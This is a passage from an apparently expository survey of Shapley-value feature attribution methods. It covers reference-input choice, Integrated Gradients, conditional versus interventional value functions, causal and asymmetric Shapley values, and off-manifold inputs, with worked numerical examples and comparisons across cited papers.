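Grouping may also make explanations more stable. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) deals with data that track several measurements over time, and each player is a block of related measurements over a stretch of time. In one test, the researchers took a single case from each of four datasets and changed only the set of reference cases, ten times. The importance maps from grouped players stayed very similar, while those from KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose estimation method, varied most. The test covered only four cases, and coarse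 maps have less room to vary than fine ones, so the result does not show that the groups are the right ones. The method also still requires someone to decide how closely related two features must be to be grouped.

### Words, image regions and video frames as players

Text and images have no natural list of features. A language model reads tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and an image model reads pixels, but few people want a separate score for the letters "ing" or for a single pixel. Researchers have tried scoring many units. According to *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (Pollard and Wray, 2025), MM-SHAP scores image patches together with the words of a text, and PixelSHAP scores groups of pixels that belong to the same concept.

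Pollard and Wray study models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. Their players are whole frames and whole words, which they regard as the smallest units meaningful to a person. They remove a frame by setting its pixels to zero and a word by replacing it with blank space. The payoff is the model's score for the correct answer. They ran six models on samples of 50 or 60 questions from each of four datasets and estimated the Shapley values from 5,000 coalitions.

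They then summarised the results in two ways. One measure adds up the sizes of the Shapley values, ignoring their signs, for the video, the question and the answer options, and reports each part's fraction of the total. The other measure compares the average size per frame or word. For the model VideoLLaMA3 on a dataset called EgoSchema, the two measures rank the parts differently:

| | Video | Question | Answer options |
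|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of the total | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Fraction when comparing averages per player | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Drop in accuracy when the part is missing | 26 points | 6 points | 48 points |

Pollard and Wray conclude that the models make too little use of video, based partly on how little each frame contributes. But VideoLLaMA3 can take up to 180 frames, and neighbouring frames often look alike and so split the credit, which would make each frame's share small even in a model that relied heavily on the video. The total contribution is larger for the video than for the question, and the drops in accuracy are consistent with this. However, the totals add absolute values, so random errors in the estimates for many frames accumulate instead of cancelling out.

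For most of the models, though, the video's share is small by either measure, and the finding that the models rely on the answer options seems well supported. In one example, objects found only in wrong answers, such as "hat" and "fence", pushed the model towards the right answer, apparently because it was choosing by elimination. Treating the whole list of options as one player would have hidden this.

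### What to put in place of an absent feature

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) notes that any value used to represent an absent feature is ambiguous, because a real input could also have that value. A black pixel, for example, might mean "no information" or be part of a black cat.

The earlier house-price model, which charges \$2,000 per square metre and \$500 per tree, shows how much depends on this value. Suppose the house in question has 120 square metres and four trees, and the average house has 100 square metres and two trees. Each Shapley value is again a coefficient times a difference, now measured from the reference value:

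| Reference input | Floor area | Trees | Difference to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero: no floor area and no trees | \$240,000 | \$2,000 | \$242,000 |
| The average house | \$40,000 | \$1,000 | \$41,000 |
| The house next door: 130 m², no trees | −\$20,000 | \$2,000 | −\$18,000 |
| All houses in the data, averaging the results | \$40,000 | \$1,000 | \$41,000 |

A zero input is easy to specify, but the meaning of zero is often arbitrary. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, describe a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. For the same man and the same predictions, gender gets a Shapley value of 0 if men are coded as 0, because the zero input is then also male, and −10 if men are coded as 1, because the zero input is then female. The scale-invariance axiom does not prevent this, because it applies only when the reference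 input changes along with the coding, and here the reference stays at zero.

A feature that already equals its reference value gets no credit, because replacing it with that value changes nothing. According to *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021), attributions that use a black image as the reference favour white pixels and neglect black ones, even when the black pixels make up the object.

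The mean avoids the coding problem but can describe something that does not exist. As Chen and colleagues point out, the mean of a gender column is a person who is half female and half male. The mean and the full distribution give the same answer for a linear model but can give different answers for other models. For a model of bicycle rentals, an explanation that used the mean hour of the day as its reference would compare the evening rush with 11:30 a.m.

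Text is harder still, because no word is neutral in every sentence. In *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, Lu (2025) examines a language model that classifies the film review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. Measuring what "plot" contributes requires replacing it with other words, some of which affect the prediction themselves. The model gives "plot is fun but brief" a 3% chance of being negative, but "practice is fun but brief" a 51% chance. Comparing those two sentences measures the oddity of "practice" as much as the role of "plot". Lu proposes giving more weight to replacements that leave the model uncertain about the label.

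### Why this rather than that?

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, argue that the reference should be chosen to fit the question being asked. They draw on psychology research suggesting that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. If grading software gives an essay a B+, the student probably wants to know why it did not get an A−, so the references should be essays that got an A− rather than all the essays.

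Their argument has a mathematical basis. They consider methods that fill in absent features from a distribution of reference inputs without regard to the values of the present ones. They prove that the resulting Shapley values are averages of simpler ones:

$$\phi_i(x,D)=E_{r\sim D}\left[\phi_i(x,r)\right].$$

Here $\phi_i(x,r)$ is the Shapley value for the input $x$ against a single reference $r$, and $D$ is the distribution of references. The formula follows from additivity, since averaging the value functions also averages the Shapley values. Each method therefore averages many explanations of why the model's output for $x$ differs from its output for a reference. The methods differ in how much weight they give each reference.

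Merrick and Taly tested the idea on a model of loan defaults. It gave a high-income applicant a risk score of 0.28, high enough for a rejection. The attributions for credit score, income and debt ratio all rounded to zero when the applicant was compared with all applicants, but were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 when the comparison was with accepted applicants only. The number of recently opened accounts had the largest attribution in both comparisons, at about 0.1, but someone who saw only the first might conclude that the other three features were irrelevant to the rejection.

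An irrelevant set of references can distort attributions more seriously. Merrick and Taly explained one person's prediction from a model of whether someone earns over \$50,000, drawing reference values uniformly from each feature's range, as one early method did. Capital gains received −0.79, nearly all of the attribution, compared with −0.03 when they used real people as references. The person had no capital gains, and neither did over 90% of the people in the data. A uniform draw almost never produces exactly zero, so the method was comparing this person with references that nearly all had large capital gains.

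Even with a relevant set of references, averaging can hide a feature's influence, because positive and negative attributions cancel. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had an average attribution of only 3 rentals for a prediction of 210, yet it had the largest attribution in over 60% of the comparisons with individual references. The hour raised the prediction relative to some reference hours and lowered it relative to others. Merrick and Taly suggest grouping references that give similar attributions and reporting an average for each group.

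The reference can also restrict an explanation to features a person can change. Sundararajan and Najmi consider an applicant who has been refused a loan and wants to know what to change. If the reference input has the same age as the applicant, age gets no credit, and the whole difference in the model's output is attributed to features the applicant can change, such as education. This explanation helps the applicant, but a regulator who read it might wrongly infer that the model ignores age.

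On the contrastive view, whoever picks the reference has to decide which alternative outcome to compare the prediction with. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) assumes that people who ask for an explanation have a particular alternative in mind, but a bank, an applicant and a regulator may each have a different one.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced Integrated Gradients for neural networks. At each point on the straight line from the reference to the input, the method takes the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each feature changes. The attribution for feature $i$ is

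$$IG_i=(x_i-r_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\left(r+\alpha(x-r)\right)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the reference $r$ to 1 at the input $x$. The integral is the average gradient along the line, and multiplying it by the distance that the feature travels gives the feature's share. The shares add up to $f(x)-f(r)$ because the small changes along the line add up to the whole change. In practice, averaging the gradient at 20 to 300 points is usually accurate enough.

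Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients give different attributions for the earlier example of $(x_1+x_2)^3$, with input (5, 1) and reference (0, 0). Under Baseline Shapley, $x_1$ adds 125 if it comes first and 215 if it comes second, for an average of 170. Similarly, $x_2$ adds 1 or 91, for an average of 46. Under Integrated Gradients, the features sum to $6\alpha$ at each point on the line, so both gradients are $3(6\alpha)^2=108\alpha^2$, which averages to 36 along the line. Multiplying by the distances of 5 and 1 gives 180 for $x_1$ and 36 for $x_2$.

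The methods' attributions differ more for $\min(x_1,x_2)$, which rises from 0 to 1 with the same reference and input. In Baseline Shapley, changing either feature alone leaves the minimum at 0, and changing the other then raises it to 1, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.5. In Integrated Gradients, $x_2$ is the smaller number all along the line from the reference to the input. Only changes in $x_2$ affect the output, so $x_2$ gets 1 and $x_1$ gets 0.

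Sundararajan and Najmi print different figures for Baseline Shapley here, 2.5 for $x_1$ and −1.5 for $x_2$. These cannot be right, because they violate demand monotonicity, an axiom the method satisfies. At its reference value of 0, $x_2$ would get an attribution of 0, and raising it to 1 never lowers the minimum, so its attribution should not fall to −1.5. The printed figures match a different game, in which an absent feature is left out of the minimum, so that $x_1$ alone is worth 5 and $x_2$ alone is worth 1. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan give the correct answer of 1/2 each for a similar case.

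Sundararajan and Najmi show that if one divides each feature's change into many equal steps and treats every step as a player, the combined Shapley values for each feature approach Integrated Gradients for a smooth function. The same happens with the minimum. Using two steps per feature changes the shares of $x_1$ and $x_2$ from 1/2 and 1/2 to 1/3 and 2/3, and with more steps they approach 0 and 1.

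Integrated Gradients takes much less computation for large inputs, but it needs gradients, so it does not work for models such as decision trees. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims for the method, and it proves four new versions.

### How much attributions move with the reference

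In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (2021), Haug, Zürn and colleagues compared six kinds of reference on five tabular datasets, using four attribution methods, including KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients. They replaced the features with the highest attributions with random noise and measured how much the model's performance dropped. A large drop suggests that the attributions found features that matter.

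References drawn from the training data did well, as did constant values and slightly altered copies of the input. Uniform random values and the data point furthest from the input often did little better than a random ranking. Haug and colleagues suspect that these references are too unlike real data. No reference was best in every test, and on a dataset of fraudulent card payments all of them did equally well.

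Later studies also found no single best reference. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) found that a zero reference did best on some tests of whether the top features mattered, while references drawn from the data gave the most balanced results overall. The mean did poorly on stability and selectivity. For image models, *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tried twelve references and found that their effects depended on the model. When uniform noise replaced zeros, one measure of how well attributions located the object fell by about 31% for EVA-02 but rose by about 3% for ResNet101.

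Such tests may be unable to settle the matter. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) explains networks that simulate physical processes, and compares a zero reference with the mean of each sample. The two references scored almost the same on faithfulness to the model, but their attribution maps for the same sample differed greatly. The contrastive reading predicts this, since two explanations can be equally faithful answers to different questions. The tests also need a reference of their own. Haug and colleagues, for example, had to replace the features they removed, and chose noise.

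More computation will not remove the differences either. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that using a new set of reference cases changes the quantity SHAP estimates, whereas sampling more coalitions only makes the estimate of the same quantity more precise.

### The search for a neutral reference

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan recommend a reference input where the model's score is near zero, such as a black image for object recognition, which is meant to favour no outcome. For text, they replace each word's numerical representation with a vector of zeros. No real word has this vector, but training tends to give unimportant words small vectors, so the zero vector is a natural limiting case of an unimportant word.

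In *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020) instead base the reference input on the model's decision threshold. If a bank rejects applicants whose predicted risk exceeds 50%, a neutral applicant has a predicted risk of exactly 50%. Many combinations of feature values give that risk, so they add a rule for choosing one. For a simple network with one layer, they use the same percentile of each feature's distribution, such as the 30th, for all features that raise the output, and the opposite percentile, the 70th, for all features that lower it. They then adjust the percentile until the output reaches the threshold.

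In their tests, the neutral reference was the only one for which the model's confidence fell steadily to zero as they removed features. Reaching zero is not much evidence for this reference, because they chose it to make the model undecided. In a more independent test, they retrained the model without the highest-ranked features. The neutral reference did best on credit card default data, but references drawn from the data did best on artificial datasets. The search also takes exponentially more computation as the network gets more layers.

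Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, also look for references on the boundary between two classes, but pick a separate one for each input. They want the sign of an attribution to have a clear meaning, so that a doctor can tell whether a larger hippocampus pushes a patient towards the healthy class. So far they have tested the method only on synthetic data. Using a separate reference for each patient makes patients harder to compare, because their attributions are measured from different points.

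A reference may not be neutral even if the model is undecided about it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan also want the reference to contain no signal. They warn that one can alter a picture of a microscope very slightly so that a network gives it a score of zero for "elephant". If that picture were the reference, the attributions could reflect the alterations as well as the image being explained. However, the absence of signal is difficult to define for a loan application, where every income and age carries some information.

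Chen and colleagues doubt that a neutral reference always exists and prefer a distribution of real cases. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, ask researchers to report whichever reference they choose along with the attributions. For the rejected borrower in Merrick and Taly's study, that would mean stating whether the 0.02 attributed to income came from a comparison with accepted applicants or with all applicants.

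## Correlated features: two ways to leave a feature out

Merrick and Taly's method averages over reference inputs without accounting for how the absent features depend on the present ones. Suppose a model uses height and weight, and only the height of a very tall man is present. The method fills in weights from everyone in the data, including much shorter people. One could instead fill in only the weights of very tall people. When features are correlated, these two ways to leave a feature out define different games, and researchers have argued since 2019 about which one explains a model.

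### The two value functions

The conditional value function is the expected output given the values of the present features:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=E\left[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\right].$$

Here $x$ is the input to explain, $X$ is a random row of data, and the subscript $S$ picks out the features in the coalition. The interventional value function sets the present features to their values in $x$ and draws the absent ones, $\bar S$, as if nothing were known:

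$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=E\left[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\right].$$

The absent features still come from one row, so the method preserves any correlations among them. It ignores only the link between present and absent features, so it can produce people who could not exist. In census data, for example, it may fill in "husband" for someone who has never married. Some papers call the two functions "observational" and "marginal".

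If the features are independent, the present values give no information about the absent ones, so the two functions are equal for every model. If the features are correlated, the two functions can still happen to give the same Shapley values. For the earlier example, the product of two features that are always equal, both functions give each feature 0.25.

The first version in Lundberg and Lee's paper is the conditional function, and the second is the interventional function, which they reach by assuming independence to make the calculation easier. The argument is partly about whether that shortcut was a mistake.

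### A feature that the model ignores

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example with two features and the model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$. Half the rows of data are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). For the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 1/2, so the two features' Shapley values must sum to 1/2.

| Features present | Conditional value | Interventional value |
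|---|---|---|
| neither | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 1 | 1/2 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only where $x_2$ alone is present. If we observe $x_2=1$, we know that $x_1=1$ too, so the conditional expectation is 1. If we instead set $x_2$ to 1 and draw $x_1$ at random, the expected output is still 1/2.

In the conditional game, whichever feature comes first adds 1/2 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 1/4. In the interventional game, $x_1$ adds 1/2 in either order and $x_2$ never adds anything, so $x_1$ gets 1/2 and $x_2$ gets 0.

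The conditional answer satisfies Shapley's dummy axiom even though the model never uses $x_2$. The axiom applies to $v$, as Janzing and colleagues also point out, and in the conditional game adding $x_2$ to the empty coalition raises its value from 1/2 to 1. The answer violates only Sundararajan and Najmi's version of the axiom, which is about the model.

The conditional function uses only the model's outputs on rows that can occur, so a different model, $g(x_1,x_2)=x_2$, would produce the same conditional column and the same shares of 1/4. Interventional values differ for $f$ and $g$, but only because computing them involves running the models on the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur. Much of the disagreement is about whether two models that always agree in practice should have the same explanation.

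Perfect correlation is not necessary for the effect. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, works out the linear model $f(x)=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2$ for features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. The conditional Shapley value of the first feature is

$$\phi_1=\beta_1x_1+\frac{\rho}{2}\left(\beta_2x_1-\beta_1x_2\right),$$

while its interventional value is simply $\beta_1x_1$. If the model ignores the first feature, $\beta_1$ is 0 and the conditional value is still $\rho\beta_2x_1/2$.

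### Conditional values computed from data

Sundararajan and Najmi looked for such effects in a linear regression model of diabetes progression, trained on ten features from each of 442 patients. The model used only three of the features: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood serum measurement. Conditional values also gave credit to the other seven.

They estimated each conditional expectation by averaging the model's output over the rows that match the patient on every present feature. This fails if no other patient has exactly the same value on any feature, because a single present feature then leaves only the patient's own row. In each ordering, the first feature gets the whole difference between the patient's prediction and the average, so averaging over all orderings gives every feature an equal share. Adding a tiny amount of random noise to the diabetes data gives body mass index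 and sex identical attributions. Including near matches helps, but the attributions then depend on how close a match must be.

This is a fault in the estimate, not in the conditional value function itself, but it is hard to avoid. According to the 2022 survey by Chen and colleagues, the alternatives are to assume a convenient distribution or to train another model to predict what is missing. One can rarely measure the error because the true conditional expectations are known only for artificial data.

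Other oddities remain even with exact conditional expectations. In one of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, the model is $100x+y$, and the data contain three equally common rows, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). For the input (1, 0), the conditional Shapley value of $y$ is about 16.1. Raising $y$ to 1 raises the output by 1, but the Shapley value of $y$ falls to about −7.9. This happens because $y=0$ occurs only alongside $x=1$ and so implies a high output, while $y=1$ leaves $x$ uncertain. The values are sensible as a measure of what $y$ reveals about the output, but someone who took them as a description of the formula would get the sign of $y$'s effect wrong.

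Their example of a failure of linearity is less convincing. They explain one model with $y$ as the only player and another with $x$ as the only player, and then find that the attributions do not add up to those for the sum of the models, where both features are players. $y$ gets 22.5 and 0 in the separate games but 13.25 in the combined one. If both features are players in all three games, $y$ gets 11.25 and 2 in the separate games, which add up to 13.25.

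The example still matters in practice because the trees in a forest often use different features. With interventional values, one can explain each tree using only its own features, since adding unused features doesn't change the values. With conditional values, an unused feature can receive some of the credit that would otherwise go to the others, so one must use the same list of features for every tree. Sundararajan and Najmi found large discrepancies in the diabetes task with just two small trees.

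### Explaining the model or explaining the data

Janzing and colleagues base their case for interventional values on the difference between observing a variable and setting it. A falling barometer is a sign that rain is more likely, but pushing the needle down does not change the chance of rain. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation $do(X=x)$ to mean that someone sets $X$ to $x$, as opposed to observing that it has that value.

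A model's inputs cause its output. One can change the income entered into the model and leave every other input alone, even if income is closely correlated with them in the real world. Janzing and colleagues therefore distinguish the real features from the numbers fed to the model, and show that setting some of those numbers gives exactly the interventional value function. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's approximation was already the right quantity, and researchers who tried to improve SHAP with better conditional estimates were making it worse.

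In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) extended KernelSHAP to account for correlations. They warn that assuming independence "may give very wrong explanations", even for a linear model.

Interventional values can mislead when features are correlated. Suppose a model computes $10x_1-9x_2$, where the two features are always equal and average 0. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and the interventional values are 10 and −9. These correctly describe the coefficients, but a reader might conclude that two large contributions nearly cancelled out, when in effect the model has one feature with a coefficient of 1. The conditional values are 1/2 each.

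Both groups ran experiments that favoured their own method, but the results cannot settle the argument because each group assumed its own definition of the correct attribution. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and defined the correct attribution as a feature's coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. That is the formula for the interventional value, so conditional values were bound to look wrong whenever the features were correlated. Aas and colleagues measured accuracy against "the true Shapley values", by which they meant the conditional ones.

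*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) argues that the choice between interventional and conditional values depends on the question. It recommends interventional values for finding out how a particular model works, and conditional values for using the model to learn about the world.

For the first case, they trained a model of loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, in order of rank. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster. This was almost certain in advance, as they more or less acknowledge, because in a linear model a feature's interventional value is exactly the change in the prediction from setting that feature to its average.

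The test of the second case is more informative. It used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model was a Lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional value recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional value, because the conditional values gave some credit to the dropped genes.

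However, interventional values did about as well when the model was an Elastic Net, a regression that spreads its weight over correlated genes. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, whereas calculating the conditional values took six hours. For scientific discovery, it may therefore be easier to change the model than the value function.

The two sides still disagree. Rozenfeld concludes that nobody should use conditional values with correlated features, while *shapr* (2025), which presents software for computing conditional values, calls interventional values misleading when features are highly dependent. Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to at least name the value function they used.

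### Detecting a proxy

An auditor may be looking for a feature that the model ignores. Suppose a bank removes ethnicity from its lending model but keeps the applicant's postcode, which largely reveals it. The interventional value of ethnicity is zero, whatever the effect on applicants, but the conditional value is nonzero. If $x_1$ in the two-feature example is the postcode and $x_2$ is ethnicity, then ethnicity's conditional value of 1/4, which looked like a mistake, is evidence that the bank's decisions are correlated with ethnicity.

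Chen and colleagues show that this works with real data. They predicted five-year mortality among 25,535 people from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index to the list of players, it received substantial conditional credit even though the model did not use it. They note that simpler methods, such as checking which inputs correlate with the sensitive feature, can also find proxies.

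A nonzero conditional value does not prove discrimination. If average incomes differ between ethnic groups, ethnicity will get some credit in any model that uses income. Sundararajan and Najmi worry about the opposite error, in which a regulator sees this credit and wrongly concludes that the model uses a forbidden feature. The size of the credit also depends on which proxies the auditor lists alongside ethnicity, as with the duplicate feature earlier. To separate the fair ways ethnicity can affect a prediction from the unfair ones, the auditor has to make assumptions about what causes what.

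### Asymmetric Shapley values

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, keep the conditional value function but stop treating all orders of the features alike. Each order $\pi$ gets a weight $w(\pi)$, and the weights add up to 1:

$$\phi_i^{(w)}=\sum_{\pi}w(\pi)\left[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{\pi})\right].$$

These are the weighted averages that Fisher described. They satisfy efficiency, additivity and the dummy axiom for $v$, but generally not symmetry unless the weights are equal. The remedy for duplicates mentioned earlier, from Frye and colleagues, gives equal weight to the orders in which known causes come before their effects and no weight to the rest.

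The analyst can specify only part of the causal order. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns over \$50,000, and specified only that age, sex, native country and race come before the other eight features. With equal weights, sex received a fairly small share of the model's accuracy. With the causal order, it received the largest share of any feature, about 3% of the accuracy, because it got credit for the information it carries about marital status, occupation and working hours.

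Reversing the order gives a test for discrimination. Frye and colleagues invented a university that admits 62% of the men and 38% of the women who apply, only because women more often choose the competitive department. In a second version, men also benefit from referrals that are missing from the data. If choice of department is considered a legitimate reason for the gap, department should come before gender, so that gender gets credit only for what it adds once the department is known. That credit was about zero in the first version and clearly positive in the second.

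Interventional values might have passed this test too, since an accurate model of the fair university would not need gender as an input if it already had the department. The ordering should be more useful when gender is not an input to the model but other inputs could act as proxies for it.

The effect of the reweighting depends on the conditional value function. In a linear model with interventional values, each feature adds the same amount in every order, so changing the weights on the orders doesn't change the attributions.

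The number of allowed orders can be very large, but two recent papers avoid listing them. *Beyond Shapley* (2026) sorts the orders into classes so that all orders in a class give the same result. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) counts the orders for groups of features, such as sets of genes.

A more basic problem is that a causal order can change the attributions even when the cause has no effect on the other feature. Take two independent features, each 0 or 1 with equal chance, and a model that outputs 1 when they differ. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Shapley Values* that when the output is 1, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/4. If the analyst declares that $x_1$ causes $x_2$, but with zero strength, the asymmetric values become 0 for $x_1$ and 1/2 for $x_2$.

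The method also behaves differently when the features are consequences of what the model predicts, according to *cc-Shapley* (2026). Medical models, for example, often predict a disease from its symptoms. Suppose an infection raises a blood marker, the marker causes fever, and a model predicts infection from both. The method must add the marker before the fever, and the fever then gets zero credit because it reveals nothing more about the infection. If the causal chain instead ran from fever to marker to infection, fever would come first and get credit for everything it reveals.

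### Causal Shapley values

Heskes and colleagues go back to averaging over all orders and change the value function instead:

$$v(S)=E\left[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\right].$$

This resembles Janzing and colleagues' proposal, but it intervenes on the real-world features rather than the model's inputs. If season affects temperature, setting the season to winter also shifts the left-out temperature toward colder values, but setting the temperature does not change the season.

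The method therefore captures both direct and indirect effects. When a feature joins a coalition, its direct effect is the change in the prediction while the absent features keep their old distribution. Its indirect effect is the further change when that distribution shifts in response. Interventional values contain only direct effects, so a root cause that acts entirely through other features, such as a genetic marker, receives a value of zero.

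The model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$ from earlier shows how the four methods differ. The columns below use the same data and differ only in why the two features always agree. Each cell gives the shares of $x_1$ and $x_2$.

| Method | $x_1$ causes $x_2$ | $x_2$ causes $x_1$ | Something else causes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 0 |
| Conditional | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 |
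| Asymmetric | 1/2, 0 | 0, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| Causal | 1/2, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 0 |

In the middle column, where $x_2$ causes $x_1$, the asymmetric method gives all the credit to the root cause, $x_2$, although the model uses only $x_1$. The causal method splits the credit because it also counts the order in which $x_1$ is set first, after which setting $x_2$ adds nothing. In the last column, only the asymmetric and conditional methods credit $x_2$, which affects neither the model nor $x_1$.

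Causal Shapley values satisfy all four of Shapley's axioms for their own $v$. But they do not satisfy the model-based dummy axiom, as the middle column shows, because a feature that the model ignores can get credit for its effect on a feature that the model uses.

Heskes and colleagues illustrate the differences with a model of daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. The model predicted similar numbers of rentals, 6,117 and 6,241, for a cool October day and a warm December day, both at about 13 °C. Interventional values were nearly the same for the two days and attributed the predictions mostly to temperature. Asymmetric values attributed them mostly to season, and causal values to both temperature and season.

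The causal explanation seems closest to what a person would say about these particular days, but Heskes and colleagues did not test it on users. They suggest the asymmetric version may suit cases with a clear order in time, where people tend to blame the root cause.

The method requires slightly more knowledge than the asymmetric one. The analyst needs a partial causal order and must also say whether features at the same level affect each other or only share a hidden cause. For example, obesity and sleep apnoea might each worsen the other, or both might result from a genetic predisposition, and the two cases give different attributions.

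### Where the causal graph comes from

In their 2022 survey, Chen and colleagues recommend interventional and conditional values over the causal methods, because in most applications nobody knows the causal graph, the diagram of which features cause which. Rozenfeld replies that leaving out the graph does not avoid causal assumptions. With two features, the conditional values are the average of the asymmetric values for "$x_1$ causes $x_2$" and those for "$x_2$ causes $x_1$", as the first two columns of the table show. He concludes that the conditional method treats every correlation as causation in both directions.

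That objection is decisive only if the attributions are meant to describe causes. Each of two correlated features gives information about the other, as rain and a wet street do. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) defends conditional values on these grounds, as a measure of how much the model depends on the information in a feature.

*Causal SHAP* (2025) tries to learn the causal graph from the data with the PC algorithm, which infers causal links from which features are independent of each other. It then weights each feature's attribution by the strength of its causal paths to the outcome and normalises the results. After reweighting, the attributions no longer add up to the total unless they are rescaled, and rescaling generally breaks additivity.

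The learned graph may also leave the direction of causation undetermined. If there are only two features and they are correlated, the PC algorithm cannot tell which one causes the other, and the table shows how much the Shapley values depend on that direction.

Other recent methods assume that the graph is known. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the graph's arrows the players instead of the features. An arrow into a feature must come before the arrows out of it, and a feature's attribution is the sum of its outgoing arrows' attributions.

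Their example shows a weakness in causal Shapley values. $X_1$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $X_2$ is $X_1$ plus another such number, and the model outputs the larger of $X_1$ and $X_2$, which is always $X_2$. For the input (1, 2), both random numbers are 1/2 above their average, so the output is 1 above its average and an equal split seems right. Causal Shapley values give $X_1$ only 1/4 and $X_2$ 3/4, because when $X_2$ comes first it takes credit for what it inherited from $X_1$. The arrow method gives each 1/2. (Sun and colleagues print 3/4 and 5/4 for the causal method and 3/2 and 1/2 for their own, because they measure from an output of 0 instead of the average.)

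Asymmetric values also give 1/2 each here. But they always place a cause before its effect, so in other models the cause can get no credit for working together with the effect. The arrow method can give the cause some of this credit, because the arrows from $X_1$ and $X_2$ to the output can come in either order. It still excludes many orders, so it does not treat the arrows symmetrically, and it requires a complete graph without cycles.

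*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) goes further and requires a full set of equations for how each variable depends on its causes, but it explains the real outcome, not just the model's prediction of it.

This last distinction matters to anyone who plans to act on an explanation. If a model predicts drownings from ice cream sales, changing the sales figure would change its prediction, but banning ice cream would not prevent any drownings. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examines when changing one model input, with the others held fixed, does identify a direct cause in the world.

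They prove that it does if four conditions hold. The independences in the data must match the causal graph exactly, the model must have learned the true probabilities, no relevant variable may be missing, and no feature may be a consequence of the outcome. Meeting these conditions is much less demanding than drawing a graph, because nobody has to know how the features affect each other. The condition about missing variables is usually the hardest to meet. If the outcome has an unrecorded direct cause, the method can flag features that are not causes. If, in addition, no recorded feature causes or results from that missing variable, the inference fails altogether.

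## Explanations that depend on inputs that cannot occur

Interventional values need no causal graph, but calculating them can involve running the model on off-manifold inputs. These are combinations of feature values that real data never or almost never contain, such as a husband who has never married. (The "data manifold" is the region where the realistic combinations lie.) Kumar and colleagues describe a model with three features, the third of which is always the product of the first two, so almost every mixed row is off-manifold.

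Suppose three models predict a room's rent from its width, length and area. We want to explain each model's prediction for a 5 by 4 metre room, using a 2 by 3 metre room as the reference input. Present features take their values from the first room and absent ones from the second.

| Features present | Width, length, area | Rent = 10 × area | Rent = 10 × width × length | Rent = 20 × area − 10 × width × length |
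|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2, 3, 6 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| width | 5, 3, 6 | 60 | 150 | −30 |
| length | 2, 4, 6 | 60 | 80 | 40 |
| area | 2, 3, 20 | 200 | 60 | 340 |
| width, length | 5, 4, 6 | 60 | 200 | −80 |
| width, area | 5, 3, 20 | 200 | 150 | 250 |
| length, area | 2, 4, 20 | 200 | 80 | 320 |
| all | 5, 4, 20 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

Only the first and last rows describe rooms that could exist. The three models make the same predictions for those rows, as they do for every possible room, but their Shapley values are very different. In the first model, area gets all 140. In the second, width gets 105, length gets 35 and area gets nothing. In the third, width gets −105, length gets −35 and area gets 280.

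We can build as many such models as we like. The quantity area − width × length is zero for every real room, so adding 1,000 times that quantity to the first model changes no real prediction, but it raises area's Shapley value to 14,140. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) point out more generally in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that if $d$ underlying quantities determine $n$ features, the data satisfy $n-d$ constraints like this one, and each constraint lets us change a model without changing its output on real data.

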